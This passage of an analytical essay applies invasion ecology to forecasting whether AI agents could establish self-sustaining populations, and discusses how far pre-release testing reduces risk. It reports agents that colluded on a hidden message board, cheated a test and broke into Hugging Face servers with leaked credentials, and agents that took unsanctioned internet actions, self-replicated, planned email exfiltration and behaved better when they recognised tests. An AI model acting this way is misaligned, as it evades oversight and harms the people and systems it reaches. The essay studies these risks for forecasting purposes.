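The two values of β are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka got by fitting their curve to OpenAI's results on a set of security tasks. Each fit used only three group sizes, and the tasks did not involve adding agents to a population, so the true value could easily lie outside that range. Crawley and Tanaka also cite an experiment in which success on software tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 of them. This supports the general shape of the curve, but the experiment used a different kind of task.

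Removing agents faster can raise the threshold sharply. In the example, it rises more than sixfold when losses increase from 20% to 25%, and if losses reach κ, no population can grow, however large or capable it is. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, a population above the lower threshold would grow to about 2,600 and stay near that size. Like most established species, it would have established without growing out of control.

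The most questionable assumption is that a success adds units in proportion to the existing population. Crawley and Tanaka justify it by supposing that a single success lets every unit add others in parallel. If each success instead made room for 16 more units, whatever the size of the group, 16 agents would gain 1.6 units per interval and lose 3.2, while 512 agents would gain about 3.2 and lose 102. The larger group would be much further from growth, and the threshold would disappear.

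The model also assumes that computers and other resources don't run out, that the mix of agents stays the same, and that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one, but 5,000 unauthorised agents would probably attract more attention than five. Crawley and Tanaka discuss most of these limits. They describe the model as a toy theory and do not claim to know whether any existing group of agents is near a threshold. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measuring success at each size, and repeating the estimate for every new AI model.

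*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from theoretical ecology, deriving three indicators for assessing the risk from AI from models of populations and ecosystems. Both papers use ecologists' equations, not the rates at which past species have invaded. A growth equation can be right for agents even if they establish a thousand times more or less often than birds do, because its inputs come from measurements of AI.

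### What agents had done by November 2026

In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI said that customer data was not affected.

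This was an introduction in the strict sense, and it did harm, but the agents did not meet the criterion for establishment because their growth depended on new arrivals. A population of toads may grow in the same way while growers keep releasing more. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. Crawley and Tanaka count the recruitment of an agent that is already running as an addition to the population. But OpenAI had launched all of these agents, and many joined only after it started further batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July.

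People disagree about how to describe the agents' behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents had done exactly what their training rewarded, and he blamed lax security, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The disagreement matters for deciding who was at fault and whether the agents were misaligned, but it does not change the step they reached. Similarly, a rat's arrival on an island is an introduction whether or not the ship's crew were careless.

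Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own security tests had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

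According to Scientific American, the institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment. All 122 runs were therefore introductions in the broad sense, and 10 (8%) became introductions in the strict sense. That 8% mostly reflects one model in one set of tests, so it is a poor estimate for agents in general. Some agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. These might help later agents, but they don't add to the population because they are not running agents.

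In a smaller incident on 20 October, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. The article is a second-hand account, in Russian, of a BleepingComputer report, and Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved. If the account is right, this was another strict introduction, by agents that people had launched and told never to give up. Hindustan Times reports that in a case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. That agent completed no step, because it did not carry out its plan.

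Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that in controlled tests of self-replication, the rate at which Anthropic's leading models completed the whole process rose from 6% to 81% in a year. However, Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that medium-sized models still struggled to complete it reliably. Such a success rate is closest to q in the simpler equation. Whether a population would grow also depends on how many agents each success adds and how quickly people remove them, so a population could shrink despite a high q if removal is fast enough.

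None of these cases produced a self-sustaining population, and none has been documented elsewhere. Crawley and Tanaka, writing in October, describe their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed such growth. The closest existing case is probably Spore.fun, whose agents pay their own costs and produce successors. But people set it up for that purpose, and evidence that some of its agents survived does not show that the population gains agents faster than it loses them.

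The lack of a documented case is better evidence against a large population than against a small one. OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so a few agents on neglected computers might go unnoticed for longer. People can also infer a population that doesn't exist. When several large American organisations had computer failures in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the organisations traced the main failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. To show that agents had become established, an investigator would need counts of running agents on several dates and evidence that nobody was still launching them.

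## What counts as one introduction when the newcomer is an AI

A rate of establishment depends on what counts as one introduction. Biologists may count species, species in each region, releases at each site, or individual animals and plants, and the same history can give a different rate for each unit. The choice matters even more for AI, because a single model can run as a million agents.

### One history of bird releases, four rates

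Moulton and Cropper (2014), in *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, listed the perching birds that people released at nine sites in New Zealand, Australia and the United States between 1850 and 1900. The list covers 50 species and 170 releases, where a release means one species at one site. It gives these rates:

| What counts as one introduction | Introductions | Successes | Rate |
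|---|---|---|---|
| A species, anywhere | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| A species in one country | 86 | 26 | 30% |
| A species at one site | 170 | 69 | 41% |
| A single bird, if each release had 50 | 8,500 | 69 | 0.8% |

The figure of 50 birds per release is invented, because Moulton and Cropper had no numbers for the Cincinnati site. The other rows use real figures.

The rate per species is often higher than the rate per release, as it is for weed control agents. It is lower for the perching birds because the 17 species that established somewhere were released at almost six sites each on average, while the 33 that failed everywhere were released at about two.

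The releases were also far from independent. In 51 cases, people released a species at two or more sites in the same country, and in 49 of those it either succeeded at every site or failed at every site. If each release had an independent 41% chance of success, even two releases would have the same result only about half the time. So the 170 releases provide much less evidence than 170 independent trials would.

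Taking a species to another country was much more like a new trial. Of the 13 European species that people released in all three countries, seven established in at least one country and failed in another. The skylark established at all six sites in Australia and New Zealand and failed at all three in the United States.

Larger datasets have the same problem. Moulton and Cropper (2019) re-examined 832 bird releases, which involved only 202 species, 89 of them released just once. They warned that treating overlapping records as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. *The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) compiles 27,723 records for 971 species, or about 29 per species. One remedy is to calculate a separate success rate for each species, as *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*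 does for 688 species.

Another approach is to decide in advance which releases count as separate. In the catalogue of weed control that Schwarzländer and colleagues analysed, two releases of the same insect are separate only if they differ in country, target weed or source of the insects, or if they took place more than five years apart. If an agency releases beetles from one source against one weed on fifty farms in one summer, that therefore counts as one release.

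### Five possible units for AI

An AI model is usually one of a family of related models from the same developer, such as GPT or Claude. A version is one particular model in the family, with its own fixed weights. Customers deploy the version, each deployment can run many agents, and each agent can carry out many tasks. Any of these could count as one introduction:

| Unit | Nearest match in biology | Are cases independent? | Question it suits |
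|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | A group of closely related species | Partly, as developers use similar data and methods | Do one developer's models tend to cause trouble? |
| Model version | A species | Partly, as versions build on earlier ones | How likely is the next model to establish? |
| Deployment by one customer | A release at one site | Weakly, as customers share the model but set different permissions | How much risk does this customer take on? |
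| Running agent | An individual | No, if the agents run the same version | How large is the release? |
| Single task | One act by an individual, such as a hunt | No, if the same agent does them | How often will a supervisor have to step in? |

The numbers grow quickly from the top of the table to the bottom. The best-known families are few, and each has several versions. In the GPT family, for example, Crawley and Tanaka cite OpenAI's guides to both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which were available by early October 2026. A popular version may have thousands of business customers or more. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a single security test. The number of tasks must be larger still, since one agent can do hundreds.

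Agents are also harder to count than birds. A controller that hands out work to twenty subagents could count as one agent or as twenty-one. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its subagents as one if they act as a single system, and they don't count a system again when it restarts or moves to another computer. In July 2026, according to Axios, the agent that created a secret message board passed its accumulated work to a new agent as its computing budget ran down. Under Crawley and Tanaka's rule, those count as two agents while both are running and one afterwards.

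### Copies of one model are like a clone

Two species differ in what they eat, how they breed and what kills them, so one species' failure to establish itself is weak evidence that the other will fail. Copies of one model version, however, have the same weights, so an instruction that leads one copy to ignore its limits will probably have the same effect on many others.

Copies of an AI model are more like a single cloned plant than a set of species. Nearly all the Japanese knotweed in Britain is one female clone, which spreads when pieces of its stems and roots break off and regrow. Thousands of clumps grow along rivers and railways, but a botanist estimating how often alien plants become weeds would count them as one case.

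The copies are not identical in practice, because they receive different instructions and tools and because a model's output is partly random. Their results are therefore correlated without being the same. If ρ is the correlation between the results of any two agents, then n agents give as precise an estimate of a rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A million agents with a correlation of 0.01 are worth about 100 independent trials, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 10. Adding more agents hardly helps, since the total can never exceed 1/ρ. A clean record from a million copies of one model is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

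Agents can also influence one another directly, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that the agents ran in separate closed-off computing environments (sandboxes) but used the message board to help one another cheat on the test. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that one agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them with the group, and that an agent later used them to break into several servers. If the first agent had missed those details, the attack that hundreds of others joined might not have happened.

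The incident gives very different figures depending on the unit:

- As an event, it is one case.
- By model version, it is one case or a few. TechCentral.ie refers to OpenAI's "models" in the plural.
- Among the agents that used the message board, about 700 of 1,200 joined the attack, or 58%.
- Among all the agents in the test, the share is far smaller. If OpenAI ran 30,000, it is about 2%.

The incident counts as one case for forecasting how often such attacks will happen, because the 1,200 agents shared a message board, a test and at most a few models. Treating them as independent trials would give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 61% for the share that took part, but the share in another test could easily be zero or close to 100%. A forecaster also needs to know how many comparable tests passed without an attack.

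### What happens to a 1% rate

Suppose that 1% of introduced species of some kind establish, and that a forecaster wants to apply this rate to AI. Suppose also that developers have released five families with six versions each, that each version runs in four different settings, and that a million agents are running in total. If every case is independent, the forecast depends on the unit as follows:

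| What counts as one introduction | Cases | Chance that at least one establishes | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Version | 30 | 26% | 0.3 |
| Version in one setting | 120 | 70% | 1.2 |
| Running agent | 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 10,000 |

The 26% is 1 − 0.99³⁰. The last row is clearly wrong, because it predicts 10,000 established populations from 30 versions, and nobody has documented one. Counting each cane toad as a separate introduction would be the same mistake. The first Queensland release was 2,400 toads, so the 50% establishment rate for introduced vertebrates would predict 1,200 separate invasions, but there was only one.

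Applying a per-species rate to each agent would be a mistake even if the agents acted independently. Most of the species used to calculate the rate arrived in groups, so it already includes the effect of releasing many individuals, and applying it to each individual counts that effect twice. If a million agents were divided equally among 30 versions, each version would have about 33,000. If those agents acted independently, a 1% chance for the version would correspond to a chance of about 1 in 3.3 million for each agent.

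### The version in a given setting

The best match for a species introduced to a region is a model version released into a setting, meaning the computers an agent can reach, its permissions and its supervision. An office assistant without internet access, a programming agent that can rent computers and a version whose weights anyone can download are in three different settings.

The bird releases support this choice. Species released at several sites in one country nearly always had the same result at each site, while more than half of those taken to all three countries had mixed results. If AI is similar, the thousandth customer to give a version the same tools and permissions adds little new information, but the first to give it open internet access may add a lot. The weed catalogue uses a similar rule, separating releases by country and by target but not by farm.

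The choice also fits the rates a forecaster would borrow. For example, each case in Jeschke and Strayer's 50% rate for vertebrates is a species in a new region. To use a rate per release or per record, such as the 63% for weed control agents, a forecaster would need to define the AI unit more narrowly or convert the rate.

The number of agents then becomes propagule pressure. Running 10,000 agents instead of ten counts as one larger introduction, not 9,990 additional ones, and the larger size should raise its chance of success. The size of that effect in birds or beetles may not carry over to software.

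The weak point of this way of counting is that settings have no natural borders. Regions have the same problem. Moulton and Cropper complain that one bird database treats the United States as a single location and the Hawaiian Islands as another, although the 48 adjoining states cover more than 8 million square kilometres and Hawaii less than 17,000. Dividing the settings more finely raises the number of cases, and so raises the forecast. In the example above, going from one setting per version to four raises it from 26% to 70%. The 70% assumes that a version's results in its four settings are independent. If each version establishes in all four or in none, the chance is 26% again, so the true figure should lie between the two. Forecasters should therefore fix their list of settings before they apply a rate, and use settings about as different from one another as the regions the rate came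 from.

### Versions are related to one another

The main objection to this choice is that versions are not independent trials either. Developers often build a new version from an earlier one, or train it with much of the same data and methods. A fault in the training could therefore affect a whole family. If all six versions in each family had the same result, the 30 versions in the example would amount to five trials, and the chance of at least one success would fall from 26% to 5%. The expected number of successes would still be 0.3, because each family that succeeded would add six.

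Related species also resemble one another, and biologists allow for this by comparing species within the same family, as Blackburn and colleagues did with introduced birds. But species in one family have usually had millions of years to diverge, while two model versions may be only a few months apart. Different developers' models may also share faults, since they learn from much of the same text. The objection is therefore right here, and a forecaster should count 30 versions as fewer than 30 independent trials.

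Counting a whole model family as one introduction is not necessarily better, because it would hide both increases and decreases in risk between versions. Successive versions can differ greatly in the abilities that matter most here. Anthropic's leading models became much better at replicating themselves in tests within a single year, so a record of harmless early versions would have been a poor guide to the later ones. One version's failure can also make the next version's failure less likely, because developers respond to it. After the July attack, OpenAI said it would restrict internet access, isolate its sandboxes more strictly and monitor its agents' reasoning more closely.

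The relationship between versions can even improve a forecast, just as a bird's record in other countries helps predict whether it will escape into the wild in Taiwan. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* found that 67% of the imported species with such a record had escaped there, compared with about 20% of the rest, although part of that gap may reflect which birds people like to keep. If an earlier version of an AI has acted without permission, a forecaster should start from a higher rate for its successor than for a model with no such predecessor, unless the developer can show what has changed.

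## Testing before release: how far screening lowers the rate

Most alien species reached new regions without anyone assessing them first, whereas developers test AI models before releasing them. The historical rates for species may therefore be too high for AI, since testing keeps some of the worst models from being released. How much too high depends on what share of the harmful cases the tests catch. Biologists have tried to measure that share for imported plants.

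### The Australian weed risk assessment

Most of Australia's weeds were brought in on purpose for gardens and farms, according to *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009). Screening deliberate imports could therefore prevent many future weeds, and Australia began screening them in 1997. A report by the Parliament of Australia states that the government assesses every new plant proposed for introduction and prohibits those with a high risk of becoming weeds.

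Officials first check the plant's identity and whether it is already in the country or on a list of permitted or prohibited species. If it is new, an assessor works through 49 questions about its distribution, biology and ecology, such as whether it is a weed elsewhere and whether the Australian climate would suit it. According to *Relationship of alien species continues in a foreign land*, each answer is worth between −3 and 5 points, and an assessor can complete the assessment with as few as ten answers. Under the thresholds in *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, a plant that scores below 1 may enter, one that scores above 6 is rejected, and one that scores from 1 to 6 requires further evaluation.

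Biologists have tested the accuracy of the Australian Weed Risk Assessment in Hawaii, Florida, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and elsewhere by applying it to plants whose behaviour they already knew. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that on average the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. A second screening step reduced the share of species left undecided from 27% to 10%.

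Other screens have similar results. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, put the accuracy of questionnaires and statistical tools at 75 to 92% across a range of organisms and regions. They also describe a much cheaper method, based only on whether a species has established elsewhere and whether its native climate matches the new one. One of them, Reuben Keller, applied it to 154 freshwater fish introduced to the continental United States. It would have flagged 74% of those that later had major impacts and 16% of those that failed to establish.

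### Why the measured accuracy is probably too high

The plants in these tests were not a random sample of imports. In *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, Smith (1999) found that 77% of the 370 species in the original Australian test were weeds, so rejecting every plant would have been right 77% of the time. All 370 were already growing in Australia, because nobody had reliable records of the plants that had failed there.

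The results also varied between plant families. The system accepted none of the harmless grasses or members of the daisy family, and it reached no decision on 85% of the legumes. In a later test on 40 species, cited in slides published by the US Department of Agriculture, the Australian system rated 34 as high risk and its American counterpart rated 28. The slides conclude that neither system could distinguish weeds from crops.

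Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, lists further problems, drawing on the methods doctors use to evaluate medical tests. Assessors often know beforehand which species are weeds, and this could influence their answers. They may drop species they have too little information about. They also tend to describe plants as they grow in the invaded country, free of their usual pests, although a real assessment has to rely on how a plant behaves in its native range.

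One of the problems on Lonsdale's list could make the screen look less accurate than it is. Plants can take a long time to become harmful, so a few of the "harmless" ones that the system rejected may yet prove harmful. The other problems mostly raise the measured accuracy, so the 90% is best read as an upper estimate.

### What a rejection means when invaders are rare

Even if the accuracy figures are right, most of the plants that the system rejects would never have done any harm. Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune (1999), in *When to ignore advice*, drew attention to this base-rate effect in screening for pests. Let b be the share of proposed plants that would become harmful, c the share of harmful plants that the screen catches, and w the share of harmless plants that it wrongly rejects. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

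P(harmful | rejected) = cb / [cb + w(1 − b)]

P(harmful | admitted) = (1 − c)b / [(1 − c)b + (1 − w)(1 − b)]

Gordon's averages make c 90% and w 30%, if officials turn away every non-invader that the system does not accept. Suppose that 1,000 plants are up for import and 2% of them would be harmful. The screen rejects 18 of the 20 harmful plants and 294 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 18 of the 312 rejected plants, or about 6%, would have done harm. Of the 688 plants admitted, 2 are harmful, or 0.3%. Higher base rates give different results:

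| Harmful before screening | Harmful among rejected | Harmful among admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 11% | 27% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 50% | 4.5% |

The middle row uses the share of Hawaii's older ornamental plants that became weeds.

Smith estimated that between 2 and 5.6% of plants deliberately introduced to Australia become weeds. At the higher rate, a screen that judged 85% of both weeds and non-weeds correctly would still be wrong about three-quarters of the plants it rejected. Its accuracy would have to reach 94% before most of the rejected plants were weeds, or 98% if the rate were 2%. Lonsdale thinks this could explain much of the disagreement between ecologists who call invasions unpredictable and those who report highly accurate screens.

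The base-rate argument is about the rejected plants, however, and a forecast of harm depends on the admitted ones. For those the result is encouraging, as Smith also notes. In terms of odds,

odds of harm after passing = odds before × (1 − c) / (1 − w)

With Gordon's averages, the multiplier is 0.1/0.7, so passing the screen divides a plant's odds of being harmful by seven, whatever the base rate. The number of harmful plants admitted falls tenfold, but the harmful share of admitted plants falls by less because the screen also keeps out many harmless ones.

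### Whether screening pays

Excluding sixteen harmless plants for every harmful one is worthwhile if an average invasion would cost more than the sixteen harmless plants would be worth. Suppose that each harmless plant would be worth $1 million to the country. Rejecting 100 plants, 6 of them harmful, then forgoes $94 million. This is worthwhile if an average invasion would cost more than about $16 million.

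Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2006), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, did a calculation of this kind for the Australian programme. Because an established invader usually stays, they counted the costs over 10 to 500 years. They found a net benefit across the range of assumptions they considered reasonable, even with low estimates of the damage from invaders and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants.

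Lodge and colleagues give two reasons for expecting the same elsewhere. A single invader costs far more than a typical traded species is worth, and a lack of choice doesn't limit how much people spend on plants and pets, so a gardener who cannot buy one shrub will probably buy another. The Australian study's three authors also worked on this review, so it is not independent support, but studies of other imports reached similar conclusions. UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows* reports that risk assessment has a net benefit of about $54,000 to $141,000 for each species of imported reptile or amphibian, assuming that the species that become established do moderate damage.

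Hulme (2012) disagrees in *Weed risk assessment: a way forward or a waste of time?*, arguing that these systems are usually not accurate enough at such low base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits, and that experts' judgements of the hazard are biased. According to the USDA slides, he would rather manage invasions as they develop than try to predict them. That is a good alternative only if people can find and contain an invader early, and the slides criticise him for assuming that they can.

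The economic case for screening is stronger as long as invasions remain expensive and hard to reverse. *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, 2006) found that the Australian thresholds are consistent with a high expected cost of admitting a weed by mistake. But screening can save money without lowering the risk very much. University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports* describes a model that would have excluded a third of the most noxious plants by turning away about 15% of potential introductions, for a net gain of at least $80,000 per species assessed. The rate of noxious species among the plants admitted would have fallen by only about a fifth.

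### Host tests for biological control agents

Before releasing an insect against a weed, biologists keep it in quarantine and offer it other plants to see which it will eat and breed on. The low rate of serious harm from released agents, under 1%, does not show how well these tests work. Biologists look for insects with narrow diets in the first place, and they don't release the ones that fail, so no one knows how much harm those would have done. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* also notes that most programmes never studied the effects of their agents after release.

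The worst failures were foreseeable, and one followed a test that worked as intended. Before releasing a European weevil to control thistles in North America in 1969, biologists established that it would not harm crops. But the test was too narrow, and the weevil later attacked native thistles, which the authorities of the time valued much less than good grazing land.

In New Zealand, biologists tested moths from one source, then released a mixture from two sources. Moths from the two sources turned out to eat different ranges of plants. The damage was slight, but the test results applied to only some of the moths released.

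Laboratory tests more often overstate the danger than understate it, because caged insects will eat plants they would ignore in the field. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* states that many safe and effective agents released decades ago would fail today's requirements. It adds that biologists can predict the direct danger to other plants fairly well, but can barely predict effects on the wider food web.

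### Escapes before the decision

Testing requires people to import the organism, and it can escape before anyone has decided whether to release it. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a calicivirus that causes a fatal disease in rabbits, in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The virus reached the mainland that October, but the government did not approve its release until 1996. By then it was already killing wild rabbits, so officials could only decide whether to spread it further.

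Other species escaped from private collections. People brought the gypsy moth to Massachusetts by ship, and it escaped in Medford in 1869. Lodge and colleagues report that only a continuing government programme slows its spread.

Escapes during testing limit what any test can achieve. If 5% of harmful newcomers escape, even a perfect test can cut harmful introductions only twentyfold. A test that catches 90% of the rest cuts them about sevenfold (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145), instead of the tenfold it would achieve without escapes. AI agents have already acted outside their tests, most seriously when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

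More realistic tests tend to be more dangerous. Growing a plant of uncertain risk in an Australian field would reveal more about it than a questionnaire, but Smith warns that such trials could be hazardous as well as slow and costly. Similarly, testing an AI agent with real internet access reveals more about what it would do after release, but the agent can do more damage during the test.

### AI evaluation as a screen

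Developers test both what a model can do, such as break into computers, and what it tends to do, such as ignore its instructions. They have one advantage over plant assessors, who have to work from published descriptions, because they can run the model itself thousands of times and watch what happens.

They lack a measured rate of detection. *Applying a weed risk assessment approach to GM crops* argues that the only way to establish the reliability of a risk assessment is to compare its predictions with what later happened. That is already difficult for genetically modified plants, because regulators have assessed so few. Nobody has a large set of released AI models known to be misaligned or known to be safe, so there are no figures for misalignment comparable to Gordon's 90% and 70%. Researchers could train models to have a hidden fault and count how often testers find it. But deliberate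 faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, just as a sample made up mostly of famous weeds may not resemble next year's imports.

Unlike a plant, an AI model may behave differently because someone is assessing it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, and that this awareness made them less likely to misbehave covertly. Insects screened for biological control also behave unusually in cages, but they eat more kinds of plant than they would in the wild, which leads biologists to reject safe species. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may lead developers to make the opposite error and release a harmful model.

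Testers can look for this by reading the model's reasoning, as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that overseers found misbehaviour harder to detect this way, but still began releasing the model in September 2026.

Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that tests can find a serious fault and that a developer will sometimes act on the result, despite the commercial cost. But one rejection is not enough to calculate the detection rate, which also depends on how many faulty models passed.

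A developer can also retrain a model that fails and test it again, whereas a rejected plant remains the same plant. Testing can therefore do more good than a border screen if retraining removes the fault, but repeated testing weakens the screen if retraining only teaches the model to pass. Suppose retraining never fixes the fault and a faulty model has an independent 10% chance of passing each test. The model then has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. An outsider therefore needs to know how many times the developer tried before judging how reliable a pass is.

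### How large a discount to allow

The table uses the odds formula to show how far each kind of screen would lower a borrowed rate, starting from a 10% risk of harm. The last three rows describe a hypothetical AI test that wrongly stops 10% of harmless models. It catches 90% of harmful models that do not recognise the test, but only 10% of those that do.

| Screen | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases admitted | Odds multiplied by | A 10% risk becomes |
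|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian system, Gordon's averages | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| Climate and history, US fish | 26% | 84% | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| AI test that no harmful model recognises | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| AI test that half of them recognise | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| AI test that all of them recognise | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

The fish row compares species that had major impacts with species that failed to establish. In the last row, the test stops harmful and harmless models equally often, so passing it is no evidence of safety.

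Before discounting a borrowed rate for testing, a forecaster has to check that the rate does not already reflect testing. Biological control agents have been through host tests, so discounting their rate of harm for testing would count the same protection twice. The discount should also apply only to the step that the test addresses. Host tests, for example, lower the chance of harm but not of establishment. Similarly, a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice is no reason to lower the estimated chance that copies of it would sustain themselves.

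The Australian system reduces the odds of harm sevenfold, but the evidence does not support assuming such a large reduction for misaligned AI, because nobody has measured how often AI tests detect harmful models. A forecaster who thinks that any detection rate between 10% and 90% is equally likely should expect a test to miss half of the harmful models. If the test also stops 10% of harmless ones, passing it multiplies the odds that a model is harmful by 0.56, which justifies reducing a rate of harm borrowed from invasive species by a little under half. The reduction should be smaller if a model shows signs of recognising its tests or if agents might escape during testing. It could be larger for faults that a model cannot hide, such as being unable to follow a simple restriction.

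## Design, deliberate spread and recall: where AI differs from a species

People control AI more closely than they control introduced species. They test AI systems, train them to be obedient, supply the computers and power they need, and can switch some of them off. These differences suggest that a rate based on invasive species is too high for AI. Two other differences suggest that the rate is too low. People spread AI as widely as they can, and an AI agent can plan and can copy itself much faster than any animal breeds.

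### Trained to be useful

The cane toad's ancestors survived and bred in the wild, so the toad was already good at both when it reached Queensland. AI systems descend from earlier systems that people found useful. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this difference removes the reason to fear that AI will want to dominate people. Natural selection favours organisms that look after themselves and their offspring and treat others as rivals. Developers and users select AI for usefulness, so on this view it becomes submissive and even sycophantic, flattering its users. The paper warns instead that chatbots will confirm people in unrealistic beliefs.

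If this is right, few released agents will try to multiply, whereas nearly every introduced animal tries to breed, so an establishment rate taken from wild species would be too high for AI.

The closest biological parallels to AI are domesticated plants and animals. In a talk described in Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI to dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. Some domesticated species can no longer live without people. Maize can't scatter its own seed, and the adult silkworm moth can't fly.

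Others have gone feral and sustain themselves without people. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) lists 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from islands since 1872. About 275 of these (18%) targeted goats, cats or pigs, which shows that generations of breeding for human purposes don't reliably prevent establishment. The figures don't give a rate of escape, because people have kept these animals in enormous numbers and sailors deliberately left goats on islands as food.

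Breeding removed the silkworm's ability to survive by itself, but a goat can still find food and raise young without people. AI agents are more like goats, because developers are training them to work unattended, recover from errors and obtain what a task requires. These abilities would also help an agent keep itself running without an owner. The abilities that make something useful can also make it harmful. People valued cats for killing mice, and Hu and Fangting cite an estimate that free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

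Training AI agents to be obedient probably reduces the share that try to escape, but it may do little to stop those that do try. It is also no reassurance about an agent already known to be misaligned, because its training has already failed.

### Whether competition favours selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that developers' intentions will matter less than they expect. His argument has two premises:

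1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He calls an agent selfish if its behavior spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

For the first premise, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI agents already differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. He adds that competition will weaken safety measures. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to outperform the first and more firms will copy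 it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Hendrycks warns that AIs could "act as an invasive species" and displace people. His argument is about what AI agents will become. He uses no data on how often species invade, so he doesn't estimate how likely the agents are to establish themselves.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are too easy to meet. Dog breeding meets them, yet it has produced many docile animals, because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random changes accumulate in separate family lines without anyone directing the process. AI differs on each point, since engineers make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rival systems.

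Hendrycks accepts that developers choose which agents to build, but argues that competition limits their choices, so a firm that refuses to build a ruthless agent will lose to one that builds it. That explains why firms select for competitive agents, but an agent can be competitive without being selfish. An agent that hides its losses leaves its customer worse off, and the customer will replace it if they find out.

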